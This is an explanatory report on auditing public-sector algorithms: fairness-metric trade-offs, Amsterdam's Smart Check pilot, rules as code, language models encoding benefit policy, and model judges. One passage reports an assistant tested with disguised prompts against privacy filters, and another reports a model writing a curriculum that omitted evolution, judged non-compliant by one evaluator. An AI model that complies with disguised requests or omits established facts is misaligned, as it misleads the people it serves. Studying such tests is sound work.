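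Group A's false positive rate is (0.05 ÷ 0.95) × (0.76 ÷ 0.24) × 0.6 = 10%. Suppose the agency wants a flag to be equally likely to be correct in both groups, so it sets group B's precision at 24% as well and still catches 60% of the errors. Only the first term differs for group B, where it is 0.10 ÷ 0.90, so group B's false positive rate has to be 21.1%.

In terms of claims, the model would flag 500 of group B's claims instead of 300. All 200 extra flags would fall on people with correct claims, and the agency wouldn't find a single extra error. No sensible agency would do this on purpose, but there are only a few other ways to make precision equal:

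- raise group A's precision to 40%, which requires a better model that wrongly flags only 4.7% of its correct claims
- keep both false positive rates at 10% and both precisions at 24%, but catch only 28.4% of group B's errors

Under the second option, most of group B's incorrect claims would go through, while group A's would be more than twice as likely to be caught.

Satisfying everyone would require equal false positive rates, miss rates and precision across groups. When base rates differ, an imperfect model can equalize at most two of these, unless it never flags a correct claim. No agency has such a model for real benefit claims, so someone has to choose which inequality to accept. The choice depends on what a flag does. If a flag leads to a stressful investigation, the false positive rate matters most, because it measures the risk to people who did nothing wrong. If a flag brings help,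 such as advice on filling in the form, the miss rate matters more, because it measures the share of people who need help but don't get it. If officials treat a flag as evidence, unequal precision will lead them to trust it too much for one group.

Whichever measure the agency chooses, a threshold that limits only the gap between groups can be met by treating one group worse. The agency could close a gap by wrongly flagging 21.1% of group A's correct claims too, which would add more than 800 needless reviews a year. The check therefore also needs a limit on the measure's value in each group.

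### Can equality law have a threshold?

EU law prohibits indirect discrimination but doesn't define how large a disadvantage has to be to count, so an agency can't take its threshold from the law. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the rule's user can't justify it as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

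The Court of Justice of the European Union decides case by case which groups to compare, which harms count, what evidence to accept and how big a gap is too big. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell call this "contextual equality" and argue that judges need this flexibility. In their view, a program with a fixed threshold would apply a different standard from the court's.

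The 1999 *Seymour-Smith* case illustrates the difficulty. It concerned a British rule that protected workers against unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The court said these figures did not appear to show that a considerably smaller percentage of women qualified, but that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time.

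American regulators' rule of thumb for hiring is that a group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's rate. Whether the British rule in *Seymour-Smith* would have passed this test depends on whether one counts the people who gained protection or the people who missed out. Women qualified at 89% of the men's rate, which passes. But 22.6% of men and 31.1% of women failed to qualify, and the men's figure is only 73% of the women's, which is below four fifths.

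Wachter and colleagues do want agencies to produce statistics, and they recommend conditional demographic disparity. This measure compares a group's share of the people who got the bad outcome with its share of those who got the good one, then repeats the comparison within relevant categories. In the invented agency, group B makes up 23.1% of flagged claims and 19.5% of unflagged ones. Suppose the model flags 20% of self-employed claimants and 10% of everyone else, whatever their group. If a quarter of group A and half of group B are self-employed, the difference in self-employment accounts for the entire disparity. A judge still has to decide whether self-employment is a legally acceptable reason for more reviews.

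One reply is that an agency has to decide whether to deploy a model before a judge can rule on it, and without an agreed number it may never notice that a gap has grown. The agency can use a threshold as an alarm, with a lawyer required to investigate any gap above it, though a smaller gap doesn't prove that the model is legal. Wachter and colleagues could probably accept this, since they want statistics to inform judges without replacing them.

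Flexibility can itself lead to unequal treatment. If nobody knows how large a gap is too large, two agencies with the same figures may fare differently in court, and claimants can't tell whether they have a case worth bringing. A published threshold would help with both problems, but agencies would also learn how much inequality they can get away with. Jacobs and Mulligan argue that the public should be involved in choosing the threshold, because an agency is making policy when it turns a vague legal word into a number or decides whether missed errors are worse than wrong flags.

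### Amsterdam's Smart Check

There is little independent evidence about systems that governments actually use. For example, *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of decisions at a public employment agency, notes that research on Germany's employment service evaluated models that were never in use. Amsterdam is a valuable case because the city tested its model on live applications and let outsiders examine the results.

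The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the journalism group Lighthouse Reports. In 2019 Amsterdam began designing a model, Smart Check, to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications to investigate. An investigator can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped that with Smart Check it would investigate fewer people and find more errors, saving €2.4 million a year.

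The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each fact affects the result.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical details. The city chose to equalise the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It rejected equal precision as too narrowly concerned with the efficiency of the predictions. The first version of the model produced these figures:

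| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and harsher on Dutch ones on the last. The figures imply that officials judged about 47% of the Dutch applications in these records and 60% of the non-Dutch ones worth investigating. The city's chosen measure counts wrong flags as a share of everyone in a group, so equalizing it leaves applicants with nothing to investigate at higher risk in the group where they make up a smaller share. If the city had brought the non-Dutch false positive share down to 13.7% with those base rates, non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would still have faced a 34% risk of being flagged, against 26% for Dutch ones.

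The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do, and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly select women and Dutch nationals.

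To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. Afterwards, the false positive share was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants. However, the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. The gap in false positive rate between full-time parents and other people also grew, and the city hadn't checked for bias against parents.

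The theorem rules out perfect equality on every measure, but it still allows improvement on several at once. Lighthouse Reports overstates it by considering it mathematically guaranteed that reducing one bias increases another. For instance, if a bad model wrongly flagged 540 of group B's correct claims while catching 120 errors, its false positive rate would be 30% and its precision 18%. Cutting the wrong flags to 380 while still catching the same errors would bring both figures closer to group A's 10% and 24%.

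### The live pilot

The city ran the corrected model on new applications between April and August 2023. The model scored 1,582 of them and flagged 408, or 26%. Caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of beneficiaries, while more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy". Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cutoff, a risk score of 0.56 that the city could have raised, was too low for real applicants.

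The bias, which was harder to explain, had returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project, although members of the team had wanted about another year of testing. The experiment had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

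People still disagree about whether the model worked. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls it "both biased and ineffective". The city reports on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Accounts of the pilot's design also differ. The Pulitzer Center reports that a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes in its technical account that the model fully replaced the old screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier results, and the applicants may have changed since then.

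The city's caution about bias has some statistical support. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% difference would mean that about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in eight. The pilot was too small to establish or rule out a bias of that size. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, worried that a model corrected for migration background could still discriminate against migrant women, and the pilot would have been far too small to test that.

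Alderman Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city couldn't exclude unwanted discrimination with certainty. Çapkurt objects that nobody can exclude bias with certainty, and that the question is how much is acceptable. She is vice-chair of the Amsterdam data commission that had approved the project, so she isn't a neutral observer, but her objection is sound. No amount of data could have met Groot Wassink's condition, and the caseworkers who took over again wouldn't have met it either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, made a similar point when he said that stopping was also a decision, in favour of a process with its own bias.

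The critics objected to the norm itself, so a better threshold wouldn't have satisfied them, but the city tried to answer them by working on the indicator. The Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients, persuaded the city to drop age from the model but wanted the whole project stopped. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. One of its members, Anke van der Vliet, agreed that the caseworkers discriminated too, but did not see that as a reason to automate the work. De Zwart asked why the city didn't instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply.

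### A threshold the agency can test

Amsterdam's experience suggests that before a pilot, an agency should write down the measure, the groups it will compare, the largest gap it will accept between them, the highest level it will accept in any group, and what it will do if the result is inconclusive. It should measure its officials by the same standard. It also needs to check that it can repeat its calculations, because when Amsterdam re-ran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it couldn't fully reproduce its earlier results.

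The size of the smallest group limits how strict the threshold can usefully be. Suppose the benefits agency will accept a gap of less than two percentage points in the false positive rate. If the true rates are 10% in group A and 12% in group B, the agency needs about 17 months of claims to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, even if it knows which claims are correct. A four-point gap would take less than five months to detect. A stricter threshold may therefore expose more people to a biased model before the agency can tell that the model has failed.

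The agency could shorten the live test by first running the model on old claims, where a wrong flag does no harm. Amsterdam's corrected model looked fair in this kind of trial, but not when the city used it on new applicants. A trial on old claims can therefore justify rejecting a model, but the agency still needs live results before accepting one. The minister should decide in advance how many wrong flags to allow during the live test.

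## Encoding rules that a computer can apply

A limit on wrongful flags applies to thousands of decisions together, but many of an agency's duties, such as giving reasons or waiting for a missing document, apply to each decision separately. A program can check these duties only after someone has written them in a form it can execute. Writing legislation and policy in such a form is known as "rules as code".

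Agencies have run eligibility software for decades, but according to Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, no American government agency publishes its eligibility code as open source. Under a rules-as-code approach, the agency would publish the legal text, a plain-language version of its logic and the code side by side, and all three would be official. Drafters can write the text and code together, or coders can work from an existing law.

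Early coders didn't expect the second route to be hard. In *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) describe a famous 1986 project that turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program. The project's developers thought they could resolve the Act's ambiguities with "little difficulty". Later researchers were less confident, and one analysis found 48 possible readings of a two-sentence provision.

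A sentence can have several readings because English doesn't mark which parts of it words like "and", "or" and "unless" apply to. Suppose a claimant must submit "proof of income and proof of rent or a signed declaration". The declaration may replace both proofs or only the proof of rent. An official can leave the question open until a case depends on it, but a coder has to choose one reading, by placing brackets, before the program will run.

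### Two rules that collide

The invented benefits agency has two rules for incomplete claims:

- Rule 1: officials must reject an incomplete claim within 30 days.
- Rule 2: officials must not reject an incomplete claim from a vulnerable person before contacting that person.

Rule 1 serves efficiency, because unfinished files slow down everyone else's claims. Rule 2 serves equity, because someone who is seriously ill may not know that a document is missing. Officials can usually obey both by phoning the claimant before day 30, but the rules conflict if nobody has reached the claimant by then.

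An ordinary program can hide this collision. If it stops at the first rule that fits, it rejects the claim if the programmer happened to write rule 1 first, and keeps the claim open if the other rule comes first. The order of the rules then settles a conflict between two public values, possibly without anyone noticing the conflict.

Defeasible deontic logic exposes the conflict. "Deontic" means that the logic can express what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. "Defeasible" means that a rule holds unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats it. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability by design*, give the example of a ban on U-turns at traffic lights, with an exception where a sign permits them. In the same style, the agency's rules become:

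- Rule 1: incomplete, day 30 reached ⇒ obligatory to reject
- Rule 2: incomplete, vulnerable, not contacted ⇒ forbidden to reject

The program can reach a conclusion only if all the conditions of a rule supporting it hold. Every rule with the opposite conclusion must also either have a condition that doesn't hold or be overridden by a stronger rule that applies.

| Claimant on day 30 | No ranking | Rule 2 above rule 1 | Rule 1 above rule 2 |
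|---|---|---|---|
| Not vulnerable | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Vulnerable, contacted | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Vulnerable, not contacted | No conclusion | Do not reject | Reject |

When two rules conflict and neither is ranked above the other, the program can't reach a conclusion. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) gives an example from Australian copyright law. One rule forbids people who don't own the copyright to reproduce a literary work, and another permits fair use of it for research. The program can't determine whether a researcher may copy the work until the coder ranks the second rule above the first.

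The ranking is easy in the copyright example because the permission exists only as an exception to the ban. But the agency's two rules might come from different offices, with nothing in either text to rank them. Ranking them takes only one short line of code, but it is a value choice about whether protecting vulnerable people (rule 2) takes priority over speed (rule 1). Whoever has the authority to set the agency's priority rule should make that choice, and the coder should be able to point to the decision.

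The agency can run both rankings on last year's claims to see how many the choice affects. Suppose 600 claims were incomplete on day 30, and 45 of them came from vulnerable people whom nobody had reached. The minister's decision would then affect those 45 claims, and the minister may prefer to pay for more telephone calls. The ranking covers only these two rules, so efficiency can still come first elsewhere.

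Small differences in wording matter when data are missing. The program treats a condition as met only if a recorded fact or another rule establishes it. If nobody has recorded that a claimant is vulnerable, rule 2 doesn't apply and the program concludes that officials must reject the claim. A blank contact field has the same effect because rule 2, as written, requires positive evidence that nobody made contact.

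A safer version would forbid officials from rejecting any vulnerable person's incomplete claim, and add a stronger rule 3 that requires rejection on day 30 if the log shows a contact. If the contact field were blank, officials could not reject the claim. The two versions mean the same in English, so a lawyer who reviews only the plain-language text could easily miss the difference.

The logic also has "defeaters", which block a conclusion without supporting the opposite one. If a file only hints that a claimant is vulnerable, a defeater could stop the program from ordering a rejection, and an official would have to look at the case. An obligation can also have a fallback that applies when officials breach it, such as a duty to write to the claimant about a late decision.

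### Do coders write the same rules?

In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) tested whether competent coders would produce much the same code, as they would if encoding were plain translation. The coders were three legally trained research assistants who had already worked together. In the first week, each spent up to seven and a half hours alone encoding four exceptions in Australia's Copyright Act. In the second week, they first agreed on key terms in a two-hour meeting, then each encoded three other sections alone.

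The researchers measured similarity by dividing the number of terms two coders shared by the average number they had written. Two coders who wrote 60 and 40 terms, with five in common, would score 10%. The researchers did the same for whole rules. They then tidied the code, for instance by standardising tenses and removing words like "the", and measured again.

| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 1, tidied | Week 2, tidied |
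|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | 4.27% | 57.64% | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Whole rules | 0% | 1.01% | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The large rise from 4.27% to 57.64% is only in shared vocabulary, and coders who start from the same list of terms will naturally use many of them. The coders still wrote almost no identical rules, and well over half the rules differed even after tidying.

Some of these differences were harmless. "If A or B, then C" means the same as two separate rules, "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", but the measure counts them as different. Other differences could change the law's meaning. The Act allows fair dealing for "research or study", which one coder merged into a single term and another kept as two. Merging them risks losing a distinction that judges recognise, because an Australian court had considered research and study separately. The Act also lists matters to which people "shall"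 have regard when they judge whether a dealing is fair, but one of the three coders left out this obligation.

Witt and colleagues acknowledge that three coders are too few to generalise from, and that some of the improvement may come from the text, because the coders encoded different sections in the two weeks. They also had no agreed correct version to compare with, so high similarity shows only that coders made the same choices, which could all be wrong.

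*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* followed this up with eight law students in Dhaka, in two groups of four. The researchers taught them a fixed method of identifying the terms, then the obligations and permissions, then the conditions. While the researchers monitored the work, the two groups' rules were 86.7% similar. When the groups encoded other sections independently, similarity fell to 18.05%, or 37.5% after the researchers matched rules that differed in wording but not in meaning. Training clearly helps, but supervision probably accounts for much of the 86.7%.

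For an agency, it matters more whether two encodings give the same answers than whether they look alike. Cristani and colleagues came closer to testing this. They asked fourteen people, most of them lawyers, to encode seven Italian legal texts, then ran the code on short scenarios for which legal experts had worked out the consequences. On average, only 6% of the scenarios contained errors. The researchers warn that this figure is biased because the same people encoded both the laws and the scenarios. They expect the error rate would rise if different people did the two jobs.

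Even the experts could disagree about a scenario. In one, Mario poisons Alberto after years of harassment, and the encoded rules lead to life imprisonment. One expert argued that the harassment was provocation, which counts in Mario's favour under Italian law. A coder can add a term for provocation, but somebody still has to decide whether these facts qualify. Witt and colleagues' coders had the same problem with phrases like "sufficient acknowledgment", and marked them with an asterisk to show that a person must interpret them.

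Encoding is also slow. Cristani and colleagues' participants needed about two hours a page. At that speed, encoding the Italian Criminal Code would take 485 hours. Finding, encoding and running enough test scenarios would bring the total to about 2,800 hours. Testing takes most of that time, so an agency that budgets only for encoding the law will be tempted to skip the tests.

### Language models as coders

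Language models could do some of this work. Between June 2024 and February 2025, a team at Georgetown University tried them on seven US states' policies for SNAP, which helps people on low incomes buy food, and Medicaid, which pays for medical care. Digital Government Hub's summary describes four experiments.

In the first, the team asked chatbots about eligibility. The chatbots did better when a question concerned one condition at a time than when it asked for all of them. In the second, the team gave the model GPT-4o the official policy documents. Its summaries were generally accurate but often left out relevant conditions or included irrelevant ones.

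In the third experiment, GPT-4o filled in a template of eligibility rules that the team had prepared by hand. Without the documents, it got all of the citizenship and work requirements right, but none of the income and asset limits in any state. The citizenship and work requirements vary less between states, so a model can learn them more easily in training. Giving GPT-4o the documents largely fixed the errors in the limits.

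In the fourth, the team asked for a working eligibility program:

| Instructions | Decisions | Does the code run? |
|---|---|---|
| A short prompt | Poor | Yes, but unstable |
| A detailed prompt | Partly good | Yes, more reliably |
| A chain from summary to logic to code | Poor | No |

The chain failed partly because an error at one step carried into the next. Kennan, Garcia Guevara and Goodman, who contributed to the report, conclude that models can help turn policy into code but still need outside documents and human oversight when the logic is complex.

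These models were from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do. But some of the obstacles had little to do with the models. States scatter their policies across PDFs and websites, and sometimes it isn't clear which version is in force. Even a better model can't apply an income limit from a document it hasn't been given. Agencies could help by publishing each policy as one dated text.

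*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) describes Policy→Tests, a program meant to turn policies into executable rules with much less manual work. It splits a document into paragraphs and picks out those likely to contain an obligation. A language model then fills in fixed fields for each rule, including whom it binds, what it requires, and its conditions and exceptions. The program repairs missing or contradictory fields, merges duplicates, and can use a logical solver to find cases where one rule requires what another forbids. Finally, a model decides whether a check on each rule could return a clear pass or fail, and what evidence the check would need.

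It found 427 distinct rules and classed 58.8% of them as testable. The share depended heavily on the document:

| Document | Testable rules |
|---|---|
| US health privacy rule (HIPAA) | 85.7% |
| Microsoft's internal AI standard | 75.0% |
| US government's voluntary AI risk framework | 43.6% |
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 33.3% |

An agency that automated every testable rule from those EU articles would therefore still have to check two thirds of the rules some other way. A dashboard that reported only the automated checks could show all of them passing while the other rules remained unchecked.

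The whole exercise cost about $20 in model use, while experienced people need five to eight minutes per rule, or roughly 36 to 57 hours for 427 rules. The quality is harder to judge. Datla and colleagues describe the results as close to human work, and the program was fairly good at finding the passages that contain rules. But when they compared the contents of the fields with human-written versions, the average similarity was only 0.24 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Differences in wording may explain some of that gap. The known failures are more worrying, because the program sometimes dropped qualifiers, mishandled exceptions within exceptions, and blurred the difference between "may", "should" and "shall". Any of these errors could turn the agency's rule 2 into a suggestion.

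Rough rules can still be useful. The researchers added three privacy rules to an AI assistant as filters and gave it 60 prompts, two thirds of which they had disguised or built up from several parts. Violations fell from 34% to 5%. However, the researchers used another language model to identify violations, so the figures depend on how accurately it did so.

### Checking a CalFresh notice

An agency can also check the reasons it gives people for its decisions. In California, where SNAP is called CalFresh, a county must send a notice explaining why it approved, refused, reduced or ended a household's benefits. The notice is often all the claimant can see of the decision. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents a system that tests whether the reason in such a notice fits the law. The system uses a language model to translate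 text into logic and a solver to check whether the logical statements can all be true together.

The system works in four steps:

1. It extracts terms such as "gross income" and "household" from the state's CalFresh regulations and merges those that are nearly the same, which gives it a fixed vocabulary.
2. OpenAI's model o1 translates each provision into a logical rule in that vocabulary. The system stores the rule with its section number.
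3. For each case, the system matches the notice to the vocabulary, and o1 translates the county's reason into logic. The system adds the facts of the case and the legal rules that the notice relies on.
4. The solver looks for a way to make all the statements true. If it finds one, the notice passes. If there is none, the solver returns a small set of statements that contradict one another, and the section numbers show which provisions are involved.

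Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla trace one case in full. In June 2020, San Diego County notified a man who lived alone that his benefits would end because his gross income exceeded the limit. He worked 14 hours a week at Target for $12 an hour and received $900 in unemployment benefit every two weeks. The county multiplied each two-week amount by 2.167 to get a monthly figure, which gave $728.11 in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, or $2,678.41 in total. The system compared this total with a limit of $2,082.

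The legal rule was that an applicant is not eligible if gross income exceeds the limit for the household's size. The county's reason had the same form, so the solver found no contradiction and the notice passed. The researchers then changed the decision to "eligible" but not the reason. The income and the rule still implied that the man was not eligible, which contradicted the new decision. The solver reported the contradiction and identified section 63-409.111, the provision that the county's reason relied on.

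The solver can pass a decision that used the wrong income limit, because it can't detect that someone has entered the wrong one. The record of the man's appeal, which he lost, shows that the $2,082 limit applied only to households with a special status. The county used the ordinary limit of $1,354 in its own calculation. The man's income exceeded both limits, but for someone with an income of $1,700, the choice of limit would have decided the case.

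The man also testified that his unemployment benefit might end that month. The regulations count only income that a household can reasonably expect to receive, so an official had to judge how likely the payments were to continue. One of the two numbers the solver later compared depended on that judgement.

For the full test, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla took 50 cases from the state's public database of appeal decisions, ten in each of five areas of law. They tested each case twice, once with the real outcome and once with the outcome reversed.

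| Area | Accuracy of the verdict | Score for locating the provision |
|---|---|---|
| Student status | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Income | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Residency | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Citizenship | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Resources | 1.00 | 0.72 |

The reported overall accuracy is 0.977, although the five figures average 0.98. The score in the last column, known as F1, falls if the solver misses the right provision or adds wrong ones. A solver that always returned the right provision and two wrong ones would score 0.5. With a score of 0.51 for income, the solver could therefore still help a lawyer decide where to start reading, but its output wouldn't justify telling a claimant which law the county had broken.

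The accuracy figure is less impressive than it looks because every failing case was made by reversing an outcome. Counties presumably don't often make errors like approving benefits because someone earns too much. They are more likely to use last year's limit, miscount the household or overlook an exception, and the test included no deliberate errors of those kinds. A program with no information about CalFresh could have caught many of the reversed cases by flagging approvals paired with letters about ending benefits.

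The income rule also makes people above the limit ineligible but implies nothing about people below it. Suppose a county ended the benefits of someone whose income of $1,000 was below the limit, and gave excess income as the reason. The rule wouldn't conflict with that decision, because its condition is false for this person. If the system entered only the rule, the facts and the decision, as in the printed example, the wrongful notice would pass. To catch it, the system must also enter the county's claim that the person's income exceeds the limit, which contradicts the $1,000.

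One of the published student rules has a different fault. Under the regulation, students must meet an exemption to be eligible. The encoded version leaves out eligibility and reads "if the applicant is a student, the applicant has an exemption". A student without an exemption contradicts that rule, even if the county correctly refused the claim. This may be one reason student status was the only area with wrong verdicts, though Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla don't give a cause. The mistake is easy to overlook because the rule looks sensible and carries the right kind of citation.

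Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla's system checks whether the reason, the outcome and the encoded law are coherent. They don't claim that it finds correct decisions. A fail means that the reason doesn't support the outcome, which may still be right on other grounds. A county could run the check before posting its letters and stop those in which an official had picked the wrong standard paragraph.

### Robodebt: a rule that was wrong in law

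A coherence check cannot catch a mistake in the encoded law, because every notice that follows the mistake will pass. Australia's Robodebt programme is an important example. From 2015 to 2019, it averaged people's yearly earnings over every fortnight, including those in which they had earned nothing.

A simplified example with invented rates shows how this created debts. Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. The worker in the earlier example, who earned $26,000 before losing the job halfway through the year, claims it for 13 fortnights.

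| | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | $600 | $200 |
| Benefit for 13 fortnights | $7,800 | $2,600 |
| Apparent debt | $0 | $5,200 |

The arithmetic in both columns is right. Averaging gives the correct answer for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight all year, so a developer who tested the formula only on people with steady jobs would have found nothing wrong. But many people claim benefits because their earnings have stopped or become irregular, so the formula was least reliable for the people it targeted.

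The programme was expected to bring in 1.7 billion Australian dollars but has cost the government more than 2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Witt and colleagues put the first class action settlement, in 2021, at more than 1.8 billion dollars. SBS News puts it at 112 million, apparently counting only the compensation. The judge in that case, Bernard Murphy, called the scheme "a shameful chapter" and a "massive failure in public administration".

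A royal commission later uncovered information that the first settlement had not taken into account. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement of 548.5 million dollars, of which 475 million is compensation for about 125,000 people, or an average of 3,800 dollars each. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the money should reach them before the end of the year. The government proposed a bill to exempt the compensation from tax and income tests, and OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that it passed in September. Somebody now has to encode that exemption too, or a benefits system could count the compensation as income.

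Witt and colleagues recommend a process they call "legal alignment" for finding mistakes of this kind. Coders read each provision in the context of the whole Act and its purpose, consult the case law, and then test the code on examples drawn from those sources. For Robodebt, one example of a person who lost a job halfway through the year would have exposed the false debt. Ideally, somebody other than the coder should write the examples, since a coder who has misunderstood the law will probably repeat the mistake in the tests.

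Even code that has been carefully aligned with the law is only an interpretation of it. Australian courts rule only on actual disputes, so an agency can't ask a judge to approve its code before launch. The first authoritative answer may come when a claimant successfully challenges a decision. The agency then knows that the rule was wrong for everyone in the same position, and it should correct their cases without waiting for them to appeal.

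## Using language models to judge standards that resist encoding

Formal logic can't determine whether a standard like "sufficient acknowledgment" has been met. Agencies work with many such standards and may, for example, have to give claimants a "reasonable" time to reply or treat them "respectfully". A language model can at least read the standard and the case together. A model judge is a language model asked whether a decision or answer complies with a written standard.

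### Setting up a model judge

The invented benefits agency wants to check whether its refusal letters are respectful. If it simply asks a model "Is this letter respectful?", the model has to supply its own idea of respect, and nobody can tell afterwards what that idea was. The agency should therefore write the standard down first, with its legal source and some examples of letters that meet it and letters that don't. It then breaks the standard into a rubric, a list of narrower questions:

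- Does the letter respond to the explanation the claimant gave?
- Does it avoid hinting at dishonesty that no official has found?
- Does it tell the claimant what they can do next?

The judge answers each question separately and quotes the passage behind each answer, so that an official can check it quickly. The judge also needs the case record, including the claimant's messages and the notes of any phone calls. Without these, it cannot detect when a polite letter fails to address the claimant's explanation.

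The agency should give the same material to several models, preferably from different developers. Running one model several times shows whether its verdicts are stable, but a model can misread a standard the same way every time.

Before relying on the judges, the agency asks experienced officials and claimants' representatives to assess a sample of letters without seeing the models' verdicts. Suppose they find 40 of 200 letters disrespectful. One judge flags 30 of those and 16 of the others, so it agrees with the reviewers on 174 letters, or 87%. That is only seven points more than the 80% a program would score by passing every letter, and the judge missed a quarter of the disrespectful letters. The reviewers will also disagree among themselves. If two of them agree on only 85% of the letters, the rubric probably needs more work before the agency can attribute the errors to the judge.

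The judge also needs a third verdict, "undetermined", for cases where the record is incomplete or the standard supports both answers. The verdict should include the reason, so that the agency knows whether to get a missing document or decide what the standard means. The agency can also treat a letter as undetermined whenever the judges disagree, though this is practical only if they usually agree.

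### A stress test with three judges

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) measured how often model judges agree about a long written standard, OpenAI's model specification, which sets out how the company's chat models should behave. Like an agency's list of values, the specification contains principles that can conflict, such as assuming that users mean well and avoiding harm.

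The researchers started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each of 150,000 random pairs of these values, they had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs, with no caveats. Many requests included a strong opinion, which made a neutral answer harder to give.

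Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered a varied set of more than 300,000 generated scenarios. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured or opposed each value. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

Three judges then assessed answers from five OpenAI models. Each judge received the whole specification, the request and the answer, and returned "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous". The table covers 5,000 answers and counts both "non-compliant" and "ambiguous" verdicts as flags.

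| Judge | Answers flagged | Agreement with o3 | Agreement with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.1% | 67.5% | 72.4% |
| o3 | 35.5% | – | 76.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.5% | 76.8% | – |

Pairs of judges agreed on about 72% of answers on average. When three judges split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so all three must have agreed on about 58% of the answers. An agency that required unanimity from these judges would have to return "undetermined" for the other 42%. Zhang and colleagues instead used a majority vote, which always gives a result but doesn't show how many verdicts were split two to one.

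### Correcting for chance

Judges can agree by luck. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for three or more judges, measures how far they do better than that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The three judges flagged 40% of the answers on average. If they had flagged 40% at random, any two of them would both have flagged 16% of the answers (0.4 × 0.4) and both passed 36% (0.6 × 0.6), so they would have agreed on 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.72 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.42, which researchers usually call moderate.

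Kappa also depends on how common flags are. If an agency's judges each flag only 5% of its letters, they would agree on 90.5% of the letters by chance. Judges who agree on 92% would therefore have a kappa of only 0.16. An agency should publish the agreement rate, the flag rate and kappa together.

### What disagreement reveals about a standard

When capable judges apply the same standard to the same case and reach opposite verdicts, the standard may have a gap that each judge filled differently. In one scenario, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model wrote one. The judge o3 passed the answer because nothing in it was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. The specification requires factual accuracy but leaves unclear whether an omission can violate that requirement.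 An agency's duty to give "accurate information" could have the same gap.

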